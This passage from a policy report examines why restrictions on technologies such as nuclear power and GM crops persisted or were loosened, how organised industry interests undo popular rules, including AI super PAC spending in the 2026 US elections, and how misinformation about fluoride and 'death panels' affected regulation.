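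Opinion turned again in 2022, when Russia cut its gas deliveries and energy prices soared. In response, parliament let the last three reactors run for three and a half months past the deadline, until April 15, 2023. *Two thirds of Germans against shutting down last nuclear power plants* (Kyllmann, 2023) reported a YouGov poll from the week before they closed, in which 33% wanted to keep the reactors running indefinitely, 32% wanted a limited extension and 26% fully supported the exit. In another poll, covered in Business Standard's *Majority of Germans oppose imminent nuclear phase-out, says survey* (2023), a third of respondents thought closing the reactors was right.

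Two weeks after the closure, the Bundestag (2023), the lower house of parliament, rejected a bill against the exit by 551 votes to 64. The vote overstates how united the other parties were, because they refuse to cooperate with the far-right AfD, which proposed the bill. Still, no later government has reversed the exit. In April 2026, a survey by the SINUS-Institut (2026) and YouGov found that 53% of Germans considered the exit a mistake and 40% considered it right.

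The law has lagged behind majority opinion for more than four years. One reason is that the governing coalition includes the Social Democrats, and 62% of their voters think the exit was right. Another is that the plants' owners have begun dismantling them and say they don't want them back. Euronews' *Kernenergie als Lösung* (2026) reported that experts were still calling for a change of course in November 2026. However, each year of dismantling makes a restart more expensive.

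### Italy's two referendums

Italy was the world's third-largest producer of nuclear power in the mid-1960s, according to the central bank's evidence to parliament (Banca d'Italia, 2026). By 1986 nuclear plants supplied only 4.6% of Italy's electricity, compared with about 70% in France.

In November 1987, a year and a half after Chernobyl, Italians voted on whether to repeal laws on the government's power to choose sites for new nuclear plants, payments to the towns that hosted them, and the state electricity company's nuclear projects abroad. About 80% voted for repeal, according to *Sì Nucleare, approvato il ddl a 40 anni dal referendum* (Vinciguerra, 2026). Closing the existing plants was not on the ballot, but politicians took the result as a rejection of nuclear power in general, and within three years all four of Italy's plants had closed permanently.

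Italian support for nuclear power had recovered by 2008, when *Nucleare, gli italiani ci ripensano* (Bordignon and Porcellato, 2008) reported a poll showing a majority in favour. Over the next two years the government passed laws to bring nuclear power back, and the electricity company ENEL signed an agreement to develop at least four reactors. The government suspended the new laws within weeks of the Fukushima accident, and in June 2011 about 94% of voters chose to repeal them.

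Support took more than a decade to return. Only a third of Italians favoured reconsidering nuclear energy in June 2021, according to World Nuclear News' *Italian government introduces draft bill on nuclear energy*. In a November 2024 poll by the firm SWG (2025), 48% said they would vote for new plants and 24% against, with the rest undecided. The two polls asked different questions, so the increase may be smaller than it looks. Support also depends on distance. In an earlier SWG survey, 59% of Italians favoured a plant 500 kilometres from their home, but only 35% favoured one 20 kilometres away.

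In September 2026 Italy's Senate gave final approval, by 81 votes to 51, to a law intended to bring back nuclear power. The law does not authorise any plant or choose any site. According to Pagella Politica's *Che cosa prevede la nuova legge sul nucleare approvata al Senato* (2026), the government now has 12 months to write the detailed rules, including which types of reactor to allow. Pagella Politica found no list of permitted types in the law, but Il Post's *Il parlamento ha approvato una legge delega sul nucleare* (2026) reported that it permits only small modular reactors, a new type that produces less than a third as much power as a large conventional one.

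Italy's environment minister hopes the first plants will open in 2033 or 2034, at least 46 years after the first referendum. The country still has no national store for its existing radioactive waste, because no suitable area has agreed to host one. In 2008–10, Italian law changed to match public opinion within about two years, but building a reactor takes much longer, and another accident in the meantime could turn the public against nuclear power again.

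### Other nuclear reversals

Attitudes toward nuclear power have softened across Europe. The Hungarian think tank Századvég (2026) found that 37% of people in the EU supported it in early 2026 and 15% opposed it, compared with 17% and 45% in 2016. These figures need some caution because the think tank ran the 2026 survey for Hungary's pro-nuclear government, took the 2016 results from a different survey, and counted people who wanted only a little nuclear power as neither supporters nor opponents.

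Belgium's parliament voted in 2003 to close each of the country's seven reactors after 40 years of operation. It repealed that law in May 2025 by 102 votes to 8, but five had closed by the end of 2025. After a 1980 referendum, Sweden's parliament promised to close every reactor by 2010. It later dropped the deadline, and six reactors are still running. Since 2024, Swedish law has also allowed new reactors at new sites.

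Taiwan closed its last nuclear reactor in May 2025 under its policy of phasing out nuclear power. In a referendum that August, about 74% of voters supported restarting the reactor if it was safe. The proposal still failed because it needed yes votes from a quarter of eligible voters, roughly 5 million people, and only 4.3 million voted yes.

Austria's ban on nuclear power has lasted longest. In 1978, 50.5% of voters rejected opening a plant that the country had already built. The ban followed, and it is still in force. According to Századvég, the share of Austrians who reject nuclear power has fallen from 78% to 43% since 2016. The case fits Freitas-Groff's finding that the result of a close referendum can matter for generations.

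Swiss voters approved a ban on new nuclear plants in 2017 and may soon vote on the issue again. Support for building plants has risen since 2017, according to SRF's *Atomkraft*, and parliament changed the nuclear law in June 2026. In the leaflet *Referendum contro la modifica della legge federale sull'energia nucleare* (2026), the environmental group WWF asks people to sign for a public vote on that change.

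### Genetically modified crops in Europe

A company that wants to grow or sell a GM crop in the EU must first get approval. The European Food Safety Authority assesses the company's evidence, the European Commission drafts a decision, and national governments vote on it. They need a qualified majority to approve or reject the draft, which now means at least 55% of the countries, with at least 65% of the EU's population. They almost never reach one, so the Commission has to decide alone, and any decision will anger some people. The process can take more than ten years and cost up to €10 million, according to *The European Parliament Approves The New Legislation On New Genomic Techniques (NGTs)*, in the trade publication Food Online.

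European consumers did not reject GM food at first. From 1996 two British supermarket chains sold a clearly labelled purée made from GM tomatoes, which cost less than ordinary tomato purée and sold well. But that same year the British government admitted that "mad cow disease" had probably spread to people through beef, after years of assuring the public that beef was safe. Greenpeace and other groups began campaigning against GM imports soon afterwards, when many Europeans had little reason to trust official promises about food.

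Supermarkets then kept much of the GM food off their shelves. The British chain Iceland removed GM ingredients from its own-brand food in 1998, and its larger competitors soon followed. A supermarket could easily find other suppliers, and it risked losing customers if it was the last to change. Since 2004 the EU has required a label on food with more than 0.9% of an approved GM ingredient, which gives shops another reason to avoid GM ingredients.

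The EU stopped approving new GM products in October 1998. In June 1999 Denmark, France, Greece, Italy and Luxembourg declared that they would block new approvals until the EU had stricter rules on labelling and tracing GM products. Together they had enough votes to prevent a qualified majority, and the Commission chose not to override them. No law created this moratorium, which ended in 2004 when the Commission approved a type of GM sweetcorn for import. A World Trade Organization panel later found that the moratorium had caused undue delay.

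GM crops were still rarely grown in the EU. In 2015 the EU let governments ban cultivation at home for reasons other than safety, such as farming policy. It hoped that countries opposed to GM crops would then stop blocking approvals for everyone else. Seventeen countries and four regions quickly opted out, but the expected approvals did not follow. Farmers in the EU still grow only one GM crop commercially, an insect-resistant maize approved in 1998, mostly in Spain.

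Meanwhile, European livestock farmers continued to import millions of tonnes of GM soy a year for animal feed. Meat, milk and eggs from animals fed on it don't need a GM label. Europe therefore kept its reputation for strictness without giving up the GM product its farmers depended on most. A ban on imported GM feed would have raised meat prices and might not have lasted nearly as long.

### A new category for gene-edited plants

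Gene editing changes a plant's own DNA at a chosen point, often without adding anything from another species. The best-known method, CRISPR, dates from 2012, eleven years after the EU's main GM law of 2001. In 2018 the EU's highest court ruled that the 2001 law also covered the new techniques. The law's broad definition therefore covered methods its drafters had never seen, whereas California's precise computing threshold soon began to miss important AI models.

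The EU adopted a separate law for gene-edited plants on June 17, 2026. According to the European Commission, it entered into force in July 2026 but will not apply until July 17, 2028. Until then, the 2001 law still covers the plants. The Commission must also write rules for verifying which plants qualify.

The European Parliament's *Plants obtained by certain new genomic techniques and their food and feed* (2026) describes two categories of plants. Category 1 covers plants with a limited number and type of changes that conventional breeding could also have produced. Once officials verify this, the plants are exempt from most GM rules. Seed bags must still carry a label, but food made from the plants doesn't need one. Category 2 covers plants with more extensive changes, which still need a risk assessment, approval and labels. Governments can ban farmers from growing Category 2 plants.

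Opponents won several concessions. Plants that tolerate weedkillers or produce a known insecticide cannot qualify for category 1, and organic farmers may not use either category. Critics still complained in EUbusiness' *New GMOs* (2026) that Parliament had failed to protect farmers, consumers and breeders. Supporters also wanted more, and Regnault-Roger, Thibier and Pezzotti (2026) point out in *Update on Gene Editing in Agriculture in the EU* that gene-edited farm animals and microorganisms still have no similar route.

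Political scientists call this kind of change "layering" because legislators add new rules beside the old ones instead of repealing them. Layering let politicians support gene editing without having to defend the GM crops their voters had rejected. Public opinion on GM food may hardly have changed. In a 2010 EU survey, opponents outnumbered supporters by about three to one. When a 2019 EU survey asked people to choose their food worries from a list, 27% chose GM ingredients, fewer than chose pesticide residues or additives. The questions are too different to show a trend, but the 2019 result suggests that many Europeans were more worried about other things.

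### What kept the restrictions in place

Germany's nuclear exit and the EU's moratorium on GM crops both benefited from veto points, which are stages in a decision where someone can block a change. Veto points favour whatever happens if nobody agrees. Germany's law set a closing date, so the reactors would close unless parliament voted otherwise. A new GM crop is illegal until the EU approves it, so it cannot be grown while governments are deadlocked.

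Both restrictions also had organised defenders, including Green parties, environmental groups and organic farmers, who stayed committed when public attention was low. The other side became weaker over time, because the companies with the strongest reason to fight a long ban can shift their business elsewhere while it is still in force. German utilities accepted about €2.4 billion in compensation for the nuclear exit and invested in other kinds of power. The chemical company BASF moved the headquarters of its plant biotechnology business from Germany to the United States in 2012, and Monsanto dropped most of its applications to grow GM crops in the EU in 2013.

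Korzekwa (2023), in *What we've learned so far from our technological temptations project*, notes that nuclear plants in the United States and France became more expensive from about 1970, although technologies usually get cheaper as companies build more of them. He argues that regulation and public opposition reduced the number of plants, so engineers had fewer chances to learn how to build them cheaply. High costs then became another argument against nuclear power. He also thinks regulators have a reason to be too cautious, because people will blame them for approving something that goes wrong but not for blocking something that would have gone well.

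Consumers had little reason to object, because substitutes were available. Italians replaced a small amount of nuclear electricity with imports and power from fossil fuels, which worked just as well for users. European shoppers could buy food made from ordinary maize at similar prices.

Europeans with diabetes have used insulin from genetically modified microbes since the 1980s with very little protest, while the same countries kept GM crops out of their fields. Patients could see the benefit, and the older insulin came from pigs and cattle. The comparison is imperfect because the microbes stay inside a factory, but it suggests that people judge a technology partly by what it does for them.

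### What finally loosened them

In the energy crisis of 2022, Europeans saw the cost of giving up nuclear power in their household bills, and Russia's invasion of Ukraine made dependence on imported gas look dangerous. Climate change gave some environmentalists a reason to reconsider, since nuclear plants emit very little carbon dioxide. But according to Századvég, European attitudes to nuclear power had begun to improve before the crisis, so prices and war cannot explain the whole change.

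A new generation of technology also let politicians change their position without admitting that the earlier decision was wrong. Italy's environment minister insisted after the Senate vote that nuclear power was "not a return to the past". Voters seem to accept the distinction between old and new nuclear technology to some extent. SWG's 2024 survey, *Nucleare italiano per i cittadini le imprese e il territorio*, found more support for smaller reactors, even close to home, although about 30% of Italians opposed nuclear power on any terms.

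The technology may matter less than this suggests. Theseus (2026), a policy paper from Turin's Polytechnic University, concludes that support for nuclear power depends more on who governs it, whether it reduces dependence on other countries, and what it costs consumers. Italy's plan is vulnerable on cost. Banca d'Italia notes that the French reactor Flamanville 3 cost more than three times its budget and opened 11 years late, and that subsidies paid through electricity bills could cancel out any saving.

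### The limits of the nuclear analogy

Scholars often compare AI with nuclear technology, and other scholars often object to the comparison. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons from one for the other. Critics point out that AI is useful in almost every part of the economy, is mostly software and therefore hard to detect, changes quickly, and comes mainly from private companies. Experts also disagree about how dangerous AI is, and it has had no equivalent of Hiroshima.

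The historian Elisabeth Röhrlich objects in *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory* that such comparisons often get nuclear history wrong too. For example, she says most crises over the spread of nuclear weapons were disputes about where the line lay between peaceful and dangerous nuclear technology, but people assume that this line is clear and that AI has no such line. Governments had to negotiate the line, and they adopted the controls they could agree on, which were not always the most reliable.

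Hatz defends the nuclear analogy because the differences between nuclear technology and AI can be informative. If a nuclear policy worked for a reason that does not apply to AI, it helps to know that before copying it. This seems the right way to use the nuclear and GM cases, but they are also a biased sample. They are famous because the restrictions lasted, and there are many more technologies that people feared at first and then accepted.

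### Would a moratorium on advanced AI last?

More than a billion people already use AI, so a ban on current models would be far harder to keep than Italy's ban on nuclear power. A moratorium on developing more capable models would let those users keep the models they have, as testing before release does, and today's models would be a good substitute for next year's, at least for a while. For that reason, a moratorium could have some of the support that the GM restrictions had.

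If other countries kept developing AI, the substitute would get worse by comparison and people would notice, whereas Italians could not tell that the electricity they imported from France was nuclear. Some of the benefits people gave up could also resemble those of genetically engineered insulin more than those of genetically engineered maize. If researchers abroad used a newer model to find a cancer treatment, patients at home would have a strong argument against the moratorium.

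Even a moratorium on AI that the public supported could fail to protect people. Korzekwa points out that the risk from most past technologies grew with how much people built, so two nuclear plants were about twice as worrying as one. With AI, a single powerful system might endanger the whole world. Italy removed the risk of a nuclear accident on its own soil by closing its plants, even though France kept dozens of reactors running. A country that stopped developing AI would still face the risks from AI built elsewhere. A moratorium would also be harder to enforce for AI, since a half-built reactor is easy to recognise, while a data center training a dangerous model may look much like one updating a search engine.

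In the United States, veto points currently work against a moratorium. A developer can release a new model unless a law prevents it, so releases continue when Congress is deadlocked. A law requiring approval before release, as the proposed MONITOR Act would, could reverse this. If officials could not agree on whether a model was safe, it would stay off the market, as happened with GM crops in Europe. But such a law would first have to get through the same veto points.

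Some people would already defend a moratorium. In polls, most Americans say AI is developing too fast, and local votes against data centers show that opponents can organise. But Chernobyl and Fukushima greatly strengthened opposition to nuclear power, and AI has not had a comparable disaster. After such a disaster, a country might well adopt a moratorium and keep it for several years. The moratorium seems much less likely to last as long as Italy's nuclear ban unless the other leading AI countries adopted one too.

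AI companies would also make a moratorium harder to keep in place. Germany's utilities had other power plants to run, and the seed companies could sell elsewhere and largely gave up on Europe. AI developers would still earn billions of dollars a year from their existing models, and could spend some of it trying to get the moratorium lifted.

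## How organised interests undo popular rules

AI companies could get a moratorium lifted while most voters still supported it. Businesses have often weakened popular rules without winning over the public first.

### Who has a reason to fight

In 1980 the political scientist James Q. Wilson sorted policies by whether their costs and benefits fall on a small group or on nearly everyone. An audit requirement for frontier AI developers puts the costs on perhaps ten companies and spreads the benefits across the whole population. Wilson called the politics of such laws "entrepreneurial" because they usually pass only when a campaigner or an ambitious senator stirs up the public on behalf of people who would not have organised on their own.

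Repeal reverses the pattern, since a few companies gain a lot and everyone else loses a little. Wilson called this "client politics", and it needs no public campaign. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that the audits cost developers $30 million a year in total and are worth $1 a year to each of 340 million Americans. The law's benefits are then more than ten times its costs. But repeal would save each company $3 million a year, and hardly anyone would write to a senator to keep a benefit worth $1 a year.

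Callander (2025), in *Regulating AI*, draws on the economist Mancur Olson to argue that the strength of the interest groups on each side predicts policy better than polls do. Callander also describes regulation as a race. Policymakers learn what harm a technology does mostly by watching it spread, but the industry gets richer and more influential as it spreads, so by the time policymakers know which rule to write, they may be unable to pass it. This is an argument for regulating early, although early rules are also the most likely to be wrong.

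Public attention can offset some of the advantage that organised interests have. Pepper Culpepper's *Quiet Politics and Business Power* (2011) compares political fights over company takeovers in France, Germany, the Netherlands and Japan. Managers usually got the rules they wanted while the subject stayed obscure, because they knew more about it than legislators did and were well represented on the informal committees that did much of the drafting. These advantages helped them much less once voters started paying attention.

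In *Short Circuiting Policy* (2020), Leah Stokes studied what happened to clean-energy laws in Texas, Kansas, Arizona and Ohio. As with biofuels in Europe, some companies fought hard only once the laws' effects became clearer. Stokes calls the initial uncertainty about those effects the "fog of enactment".

Ohio's legislature voted almost unanimously in 2008 to make utilities get 12.5% of their electricity from renewable sources by 2025. It froze the requirement for two years in 2014 and cut the target to 8.5% in 2019. The 2019 law also subsidised two nuclear plants owned by a subsidiary of the utility FirstEnergy, which had secretly channelled about $60 million to a group controlled by the speaker of the Ohio House. A jury convicted the speaker of racketeering in 2023. Legislators had repealed the nuclear subsidy by then but left the weaker renewable target in place. The bribery makes Ohio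 an extreme case, and many other states have raised their clean-energy targets.

### Delays, committees and courts

Opponents can stop a rule most easily before it takes effect. In 2010 Congress required chain restaurants to put calorie counts on their menus. Pizza chains, supermarkets and convenience stores fought the detailed regulations, and the government postponed them three times, so the labels did not become compulsory until May 2018. Colorado's legislators likewise postponed their 2024 AI law before replacing it.

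Committees can weaken a bill with little publicity. In August 2024, a California Assembly committee amended SB 1047, a state bill on the safety of the largest AI models, removing a proposed state office and limiting the state's power to sue a developer before any harm had occurred. Anthropic, which had asked for similar changes, then gave the bill cautious support. Much of the industry still opposed it. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill and signed a milder law the next year.

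Companies can also challenge a rule in court, where its popularity has little bearing on the outcome. In 2009 Congress ordered picture warnings on cigarette packs. Tobacco companies argued that the government could not force them to display such messages, and an appeals court struck down the first set of pictures in 2012. A federal judge in Texas was still blocking the second set in January 2025. AI developers could make a similar free-speech argument against having to publish safety plans, though US courts have generally been more tolerant of rules that require plain factual disclosures.

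### Vermont's food labels

Around nine in ten Americans told pollsters in the early 2010s that they wanted labels on genetically modified food. Connecticut and Maine passed labelling laws that would take effect only if enough other states joined them. Vermont's law, which the governor signed in May 2014, had no such condition. It gave companies until July 1, 2016, to comply and set fines of up to $1,000 a day for each unlabelled product.

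Food manufacturers sued within weeks, but in April 2015 a federal judge refused to suspend Vermont's law. The manufacturers also asked Congress to override it. That July the House voted 275 to 150 for a bill that would have kept labelling voluntary nationwide, but a similar bill failed in the Senate in March 2016. Separate packaging for a state of about 625,000 people was impractical, so as the deadline approached, Campbell's, General Mills, Mars and Kellogg's said they would label their products across the country, which briefly made Vermont's rule a national standard.

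The same deadline led senators to compromise. Congress passed a federal labelling law in mid-July, and President Obama signed it on July 29, four weeks after Vermont's law took effect. The new law cancelled the state's requirement immediately but gave the Department of Agriculture two years to write a replacement. Companies could print a scannable code instead of a written disclosure. The department also exempted many highly refined ingredients, such as sugar and oil, and labels did not become compulsory until January 2022.

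Members of Congress could truthfully tell voters that they had supported mandatory labels. A weak federal AI law could work the same way, since few voters would know whether it was stricter than the state laws it replaced.

The food industry may have been wrong to fight GM labels. The economists Jane Kolodinsky and Jayson Lusk later found that after the labels appeared in Vermont, opposition to GM food fell there by about a fifth compared with the rest of the country.

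### Net neutrality

Net neutrality is the principle that internet providers should treat all online traffic alike, without blocking or slowing some websites or charging them for faster delivery. In February 2015 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) adopted strict net neutrality rules by three votes to two. To do so, it put broadband in the same legal category as telephone service. Internet providers sued and lost in June 2016.

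Internet providers opposed to the net neutrality rules did better after the presidency changed hands. In December 2017 the FCC, which now had a Republican majority, voted three to two to repeal the rules, after a public consultation in which many of the comments were fake. A University of Maryland survey that month gave voters the arguments for and against repeal, and 83% opposed it, including three-quarters of Republicans. The Senate voted to reverse the repeal in May 2018, but the House never voted on it.

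The FCC restored the net neutrality rules in April 2024, again by a three-to-two vote. Broadband providers sued once more, and an appeals court suspended the rules before they took effect, then struck them down on January 2, 2025. The Supreme Court had recently told judges to stop deferring to agencies' readings of unclear laws, and the appeals court decided that broadband did not belong in the same legal category as telephone service.

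The federal rules were vulnerable mainly because they depended on how five commissioners interpreted old communications laws, not because they lacked public support. Congress never passed a law to settle the question.

California passed its own net neutrality law in 2018. The federal government sued the same day, and the FCC's repeal order also barred states from adopting such rules. In 2019 an appeals court upheld the repeal but struck down the ban on state rules. The FCC had given up the authority to regulate broadband in this way, so it could not use that authority to stop the states. Another court upheld California's law in 2022, and the providers dropped their case.

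Vermont lost its labels to an act of Congress, but California's rules survived because only an agency had tried to override them. President Trump's order against state AI laws looks more like the California case because no act of Congress backs it.

### AI money in the 2026 elections

Companies can also try to influence who makes the rules. In the United States they often do this through super PACs, committees that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections if they don't coordinate with candidates.

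Leading the Future, the largest super PAC network opposed to strict AI rules, launched in August 2025. Its stated mission includes opposing policies that "stifle innovation" and the people who support them, according to Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (2026). It wants a single national standard to replace state laws. Koltai reported in *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs* (2026) that the network had received $125 million from OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, his wife Anna, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and its founders.

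Its main rival, Public First, wants stronger safeguards. Anthropic has given $40 million to its nonprofit arm, Public First Action. Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, notes that Anthropic barred its money from being spent on elections. But Public First Action passed about $24 million to super PACs, according to Koltai's figures. Even if other donors supplied all of it, a gift that covers a nonprofit's other costs frees up money for elections.

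Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) put total donations from AI companies, executives and investors at more than $180 million. That includes gifts to nonprofits that don't have to name their donors. The groups spent much less than this on candidates, and the published totals cover different things:

- WYSU (2026) reported a count of $43.3 million by the research group OpenSecrets, which covered AI-focused super PACs' spending on congressional races up to mid-July.
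- Gage gives $72.3 million up to November 6, without crypto. Groups that wanted lighter regulation spent $27.9 million of this, and groups that wanted more regulation or less industry influence spent $44.4 million.
- Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, gives $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats, also without crypto.
- White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, gives $250 million, but about $170 million of that came from the cryptocurrency industry.

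On Gage's count, then, the industry's opponents and the companies that favour regulation together outspent the side that wanted less of it.

Koltai examined more than 300 online video campaigns and found that the ads often did not mention AI. One group funded by Leading the Future praised a Utah Democrat for having "fought back against MAGA", while another called a Texas Republican a "MAGA warrior". Public First's groups also tailored their message to each party's voters. These choices would make sense if both networks wanted grateful politicians more than a public argument about AI. Culpepper's research suggests that the side opposed to regulation would do badly in such an argument.

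### The Bores primary

The most expensive contest between the two networks was the Democratic primary for a Manhattan seat in Congress. One candidate, the state assemblyman Alex Bores, had co-written the RAISE Act, New York's frontier AI law. Leading the Future spent about $8 million against him. Pro-safety super PACs spent a total of $19 million supporting him, according to Rogelberg (2026) in *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war*, and Stan puts Public First's share at about $15 million.

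Bores lost in June to Micah Lasher, but this did not give Leading the Future a friendlier member of Congress. Lasher had co-sponsored the RAISE Act and supports a moratorium on data centers. On election night he told the two AI companies that he would not be "taking my cues from either of you". He had been the favourite, with $10 million of help from the former mayor Michael Bloomberg, so the result is weak evidence of what the AI money achieved.

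The attack may have helped Bores. Weigel (2025), in *Trump’s AI agenda sails toward an iceberg of bipartisan populist fury*, observed that Bores was far from the front of the race when Leading the Future made him its first target. Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, a group that campaigns for AI safety laws, argued in Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026) that the backlash brought Bores within a few thousand votes of winning. Calvin has an interest in that explanation, and the $19 million spent in Bores's favour must have helped too.

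Leading the Future may have targeted Bores mainly to deter other politicians. Adam Kovacevich, who runs a technology trade group, told Rogelberg that such spending is partly a signal that anyone who leads a push for AI regulation without the industry's input can expect to be a target. If the threat works, its effect is hard to see because the deterred bills are never introduced. It did not work on Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator in Utah. The White House had pressed him to drop an AI transparency bill, and he criticised AI super PACs in his campaign for the state Senate and won.

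### What happened in November

The AI super PACs became more cautious after New York. Sledge calculated in late October that only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. Leading the Future entered three competitive races and lost them all, according to Gage. In the largest, a Senate race in South Carolina, it spent $4.8 million supporting the Republican Darline Graham, whose opponent called her "Data Center Darline".

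The Democrats Public First backed won, but most of the Republicans it backed lost. Two groups that want to make AI money a liability for politicians had the best record. All five of Guardrails Alliance's general-election targets lost, as did all six of Tomorrow Together's. But most of these targets were Republicans, who did badly almost everywhere that year.

Crypto spending makes the combined results look more dramatic. White's *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways* (2026) found that the side backed by the crypto and AI industries had lost nine of the twelve competitive races called by November 4. Most of the money spent on losing candidates went to a single race, in which the crypto industry spent $64 million trying to keep the Democrat Sherrod Brown out of the Senate.

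A high win rate can also overstate a group's influence. CNBC reported during the primaries that 25 of the 28 candidates Leading the Future had backed had won and one had lost. White shows how a group can produce such a record by backing candidates who would win anyway. The main crypto network claimed a win rate of about 92% in 2026. It won all 74 races in which its candidate was the favourite, but only 10 of the 18 competitive ones.

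Public First called the results "a crushing blow" to the industry's campaign against regulation. Leading the Future, which had just over $20 million left, said it had always planned for several elections and that 2028 would show "who actually cares". OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working. In Politico's *Silicon Valley’s anti-regulation super PACs lose their fear factor*, Calvin said politicians no longer seemed particularly afraid of Leading the Future.

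Calvin is probably right for now, but such a threat doesn't have to last long to be useful. The crypto industry claimed credit when Brown lost his seat in 2024. By the time he won a seat again in 2026, Congress had passed a digital currency law the industry wanted.

### When companies want rules

Companies sometimes ask for regulation because they like the alternative less. Constantin (2026), in *Silicon Valley paid to kill AI regulation*, summarised a June Politico report in which executives at frontier AI companies asked for a formal federal framework. The industry had donated heavily to Trump, hoping he would leave AI alone, but his administration put export controls on Anthropic and managed the launch of OpenAI's latest model. The executives considered these improvised restrictions more damaging than anything President Biden had proposed. A company can plan a launch more easily around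 a law with fixed deadlines than around an official's changing demands.

The restaurant industry's main trade association supported a federal calorie-labelling rule in 2010 for similar reasons, since it would replace a growing number of city and state rules.

A rule can also hold back competitors. A licence that costs $20 million is a minor expense for OpenAI but could put a start-up out of business. Callander warns that the first companies in a market can lobby for standards that suit their own technology. Later companies have to imitate them, and other approaches that might be safer go untried. Leading the Future's backers, who include the president of an established company, make a related complaint that regulation protects established companies.

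Critics of the industry worry about capture, in which regulators come to serve the companies they are supposed to control. The AI Now Institute, a research group that studies the industry's power, points out that Altman told Congress in 2023 that regulation was "essential". OpenAI was lobbying against SB 1047 within fifteen months. AI Now also objects that companies such as Anthropic and Scale AI helped shape the standards that government institutes used to test AI models.

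Regulators need help from companies because outsiders can't test a model without access to it, and few people outside the industry know how. Accepting that help therefore doesn't prove that regulators have been captured. It is more worrying when companies support only rules that place no burden on them. Anthropic's cautious support for SB 1047 is a mixed example, because the bill would have imposed real duties on the company, but Anthropic supported it only after amendments it had asked for.

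Callander hopes that competition between AI companies will carry over into politics, so that they expose each other's weak arguments and no single bloc dominates. The 2026 elections partly fit that hope, with Anthropic and OpenAI's president funding opposite sides. But companies can change sides or lose interest, and Public First would be much weaker if Anthropic withdrew its money.

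## What misinformation does to regulation

Opponents of a rule can also spread false claims about it, with or without an industry's money. These claims can damage a rule in three ways. They can change the minds of much of the public. They can alarm a small group enough to fill a council meeting while everyone else ignores the subject. They can also mislead officials about what the public wants without changing any voter's mind. Misinformation is different from ignorance, such as that of the Canadians who never noticed their carbon rebates.

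### Fluoride in drinking water

American cities began adding fluoride to their water in 1945 to prevent tooth decay, and the main medical and dental associations soon endorsed it. But voters rejected fluoridation in roughly six out of ten local referendums in the 1950s and 1960s. Mueller, in *The Politics of Fluoridation in Seven California Cities*, counted 11 California communities that had voted for it and more than 25 that had voted against it.

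Some opponents of fluoridation claimed that fluoride was rat poison or part of a communist plot. Researchers at first suggested that voters who felt powerless were using the referendums to defy experts. In 1968, the political scientist Harvey Sapolsky offered a simpler explanation, which was that voters heard one doctor say fluoride was safe and another say it was dangerous, couldn't tell who was right, and chose to leave the water as it was. If so, opponents could win by creating doubt, even if most voters didn't believe their claims.

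Doubt hurts a new measure most when voters decide on it directly. Robert Crain, Elihu Katz and Donald Rosenthal compared hundreds of cities and found that fluoridation did better where a mayor or city manager supported it and the city avoided a referendum. Once a town has fluoridated its water, doubt about changing the water may protect fluoridation. In 2023, voters in Brigham City, Utah, rejected a proposal to remove fluoride, according to ADA News' *Utah city defeats ballot measure to remove fluoride from drinking water*.

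A small number of opponents can also win without a vote. San Antonio's voters rejected fluoridation by 68% to 32% in 1966. When the city council considered it again in 1977, opponents "raised such a fuss" that the council gave up, according to *San Antonio's Battle Over Fluoridation* in The Wilson Quarterly. The council could tell from the fuss how strongly some residents felt, but not how many agreed with them.

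No large industry stood to lose much from fluoride, and its supporters have sometimes had more money than its opponents. In Portland, Oregon, supporters spent nearly $900,000 on a 2013 referendum, three times as much as opponents, and lost by 61% to 39%, according to Portland Monthly (2025). In recent votes, opposition has come mainly from the libertarian right and the environmental left.

Utah and then Florida banned fluoridation statewide in 2025. Neither state held a referendum, and Utah's ban overrode Brigham City's vote two years earlier to keep fluoride in its water. Exaggerated claims about the dangers of fluoride probably helped the bans pass, but supporters also argued that a government shouldn't medicate people without their consent. Fact-checkers can't refute that argument because it is about values.

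Scientists also disagree about the dose. In 2024 the US National Toxicology Program concluded with moderate confidence that water with more than 1.5 milligrams of fluoride per litre is associated with lower IQ in children. It said it did not have enough evidence to judge the effect of 0.7 milligrams per litre, the level recommended in the United States. A 2024 review by Cochrane, a network that assesses medical evidence, found that fluoridation prevents less tooth decay than it did before fluoride toothpaste became common. The claim that fluoridated water is poisoning American children goes well beyond this evidence, but doubting that the remaining benefit is worth any risk does not.

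### "Death panels"

In August 2009 Sarah Palin, the previous year's Republican candidate for vice-president, wrote that under President Obama's health reform her parents or her disabled son would face a "death panel" of officials deciding whether they deserved care. No version of the reform contained such a panel. The House bill would have paid doctors for discussing end-of-life care with older patients who wanted to. In a Pew poll that month, 86% of Americans had heard the claim about death panels, and three in ten of those believed it.

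Congress passed the Affordable Care Act anyway but left out the clause on end-of-life discussions. Medicare did not start paying for them routinely until 2016. After the Act passed, critics applied the "death panel" label to a board it created to restrain Medicare spending. Hospitals, doctors and drug companies already disliked the board because it could cut their payments. Congress abolished it in 2018, before anyone had served on it.

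To test whether corrections work, Brendan Nyhan, Jason Reifler and Peter Ubel gave people a news article about Palin's death-panel claim, with or without a correction. The correction reduced belief among people who disliked Palin and among her less politically informed supporters, but it made her better-informed supporters more likely to believe the claim. Later research suggests that this kind of backfire is rare. Thomas Wood and Ethan Porter tested corrections on 52 issues with more than 10,000 people and found hardly any sign of it.

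The effect of a correction also depends on who makes it. Adam Berinsky found that the most effective rebuttal of the death-panel rumour came from a Republican politician, who had no obvious reason to defend Obama's plan. A Republican legislator could probably correct a false claim about an AI law more effectively than a safety campaigner. But correcting people's beliefs may not change how they vote. In experiments during the 2016 election, fact-checks made Donald Trump's supporters more accurate about what he had said without making them like him less.

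### Fake comments to regulators

US agencies generally have to invite public comments before they adopt or repeal a rule. When the FCC proposed to repeal its net neutrality rules in 2017, it received more than 22 million comments. The New York Attorney General later found that nearly 18 million of them were fake (Arbel, 2021, *New York Attorney General*).

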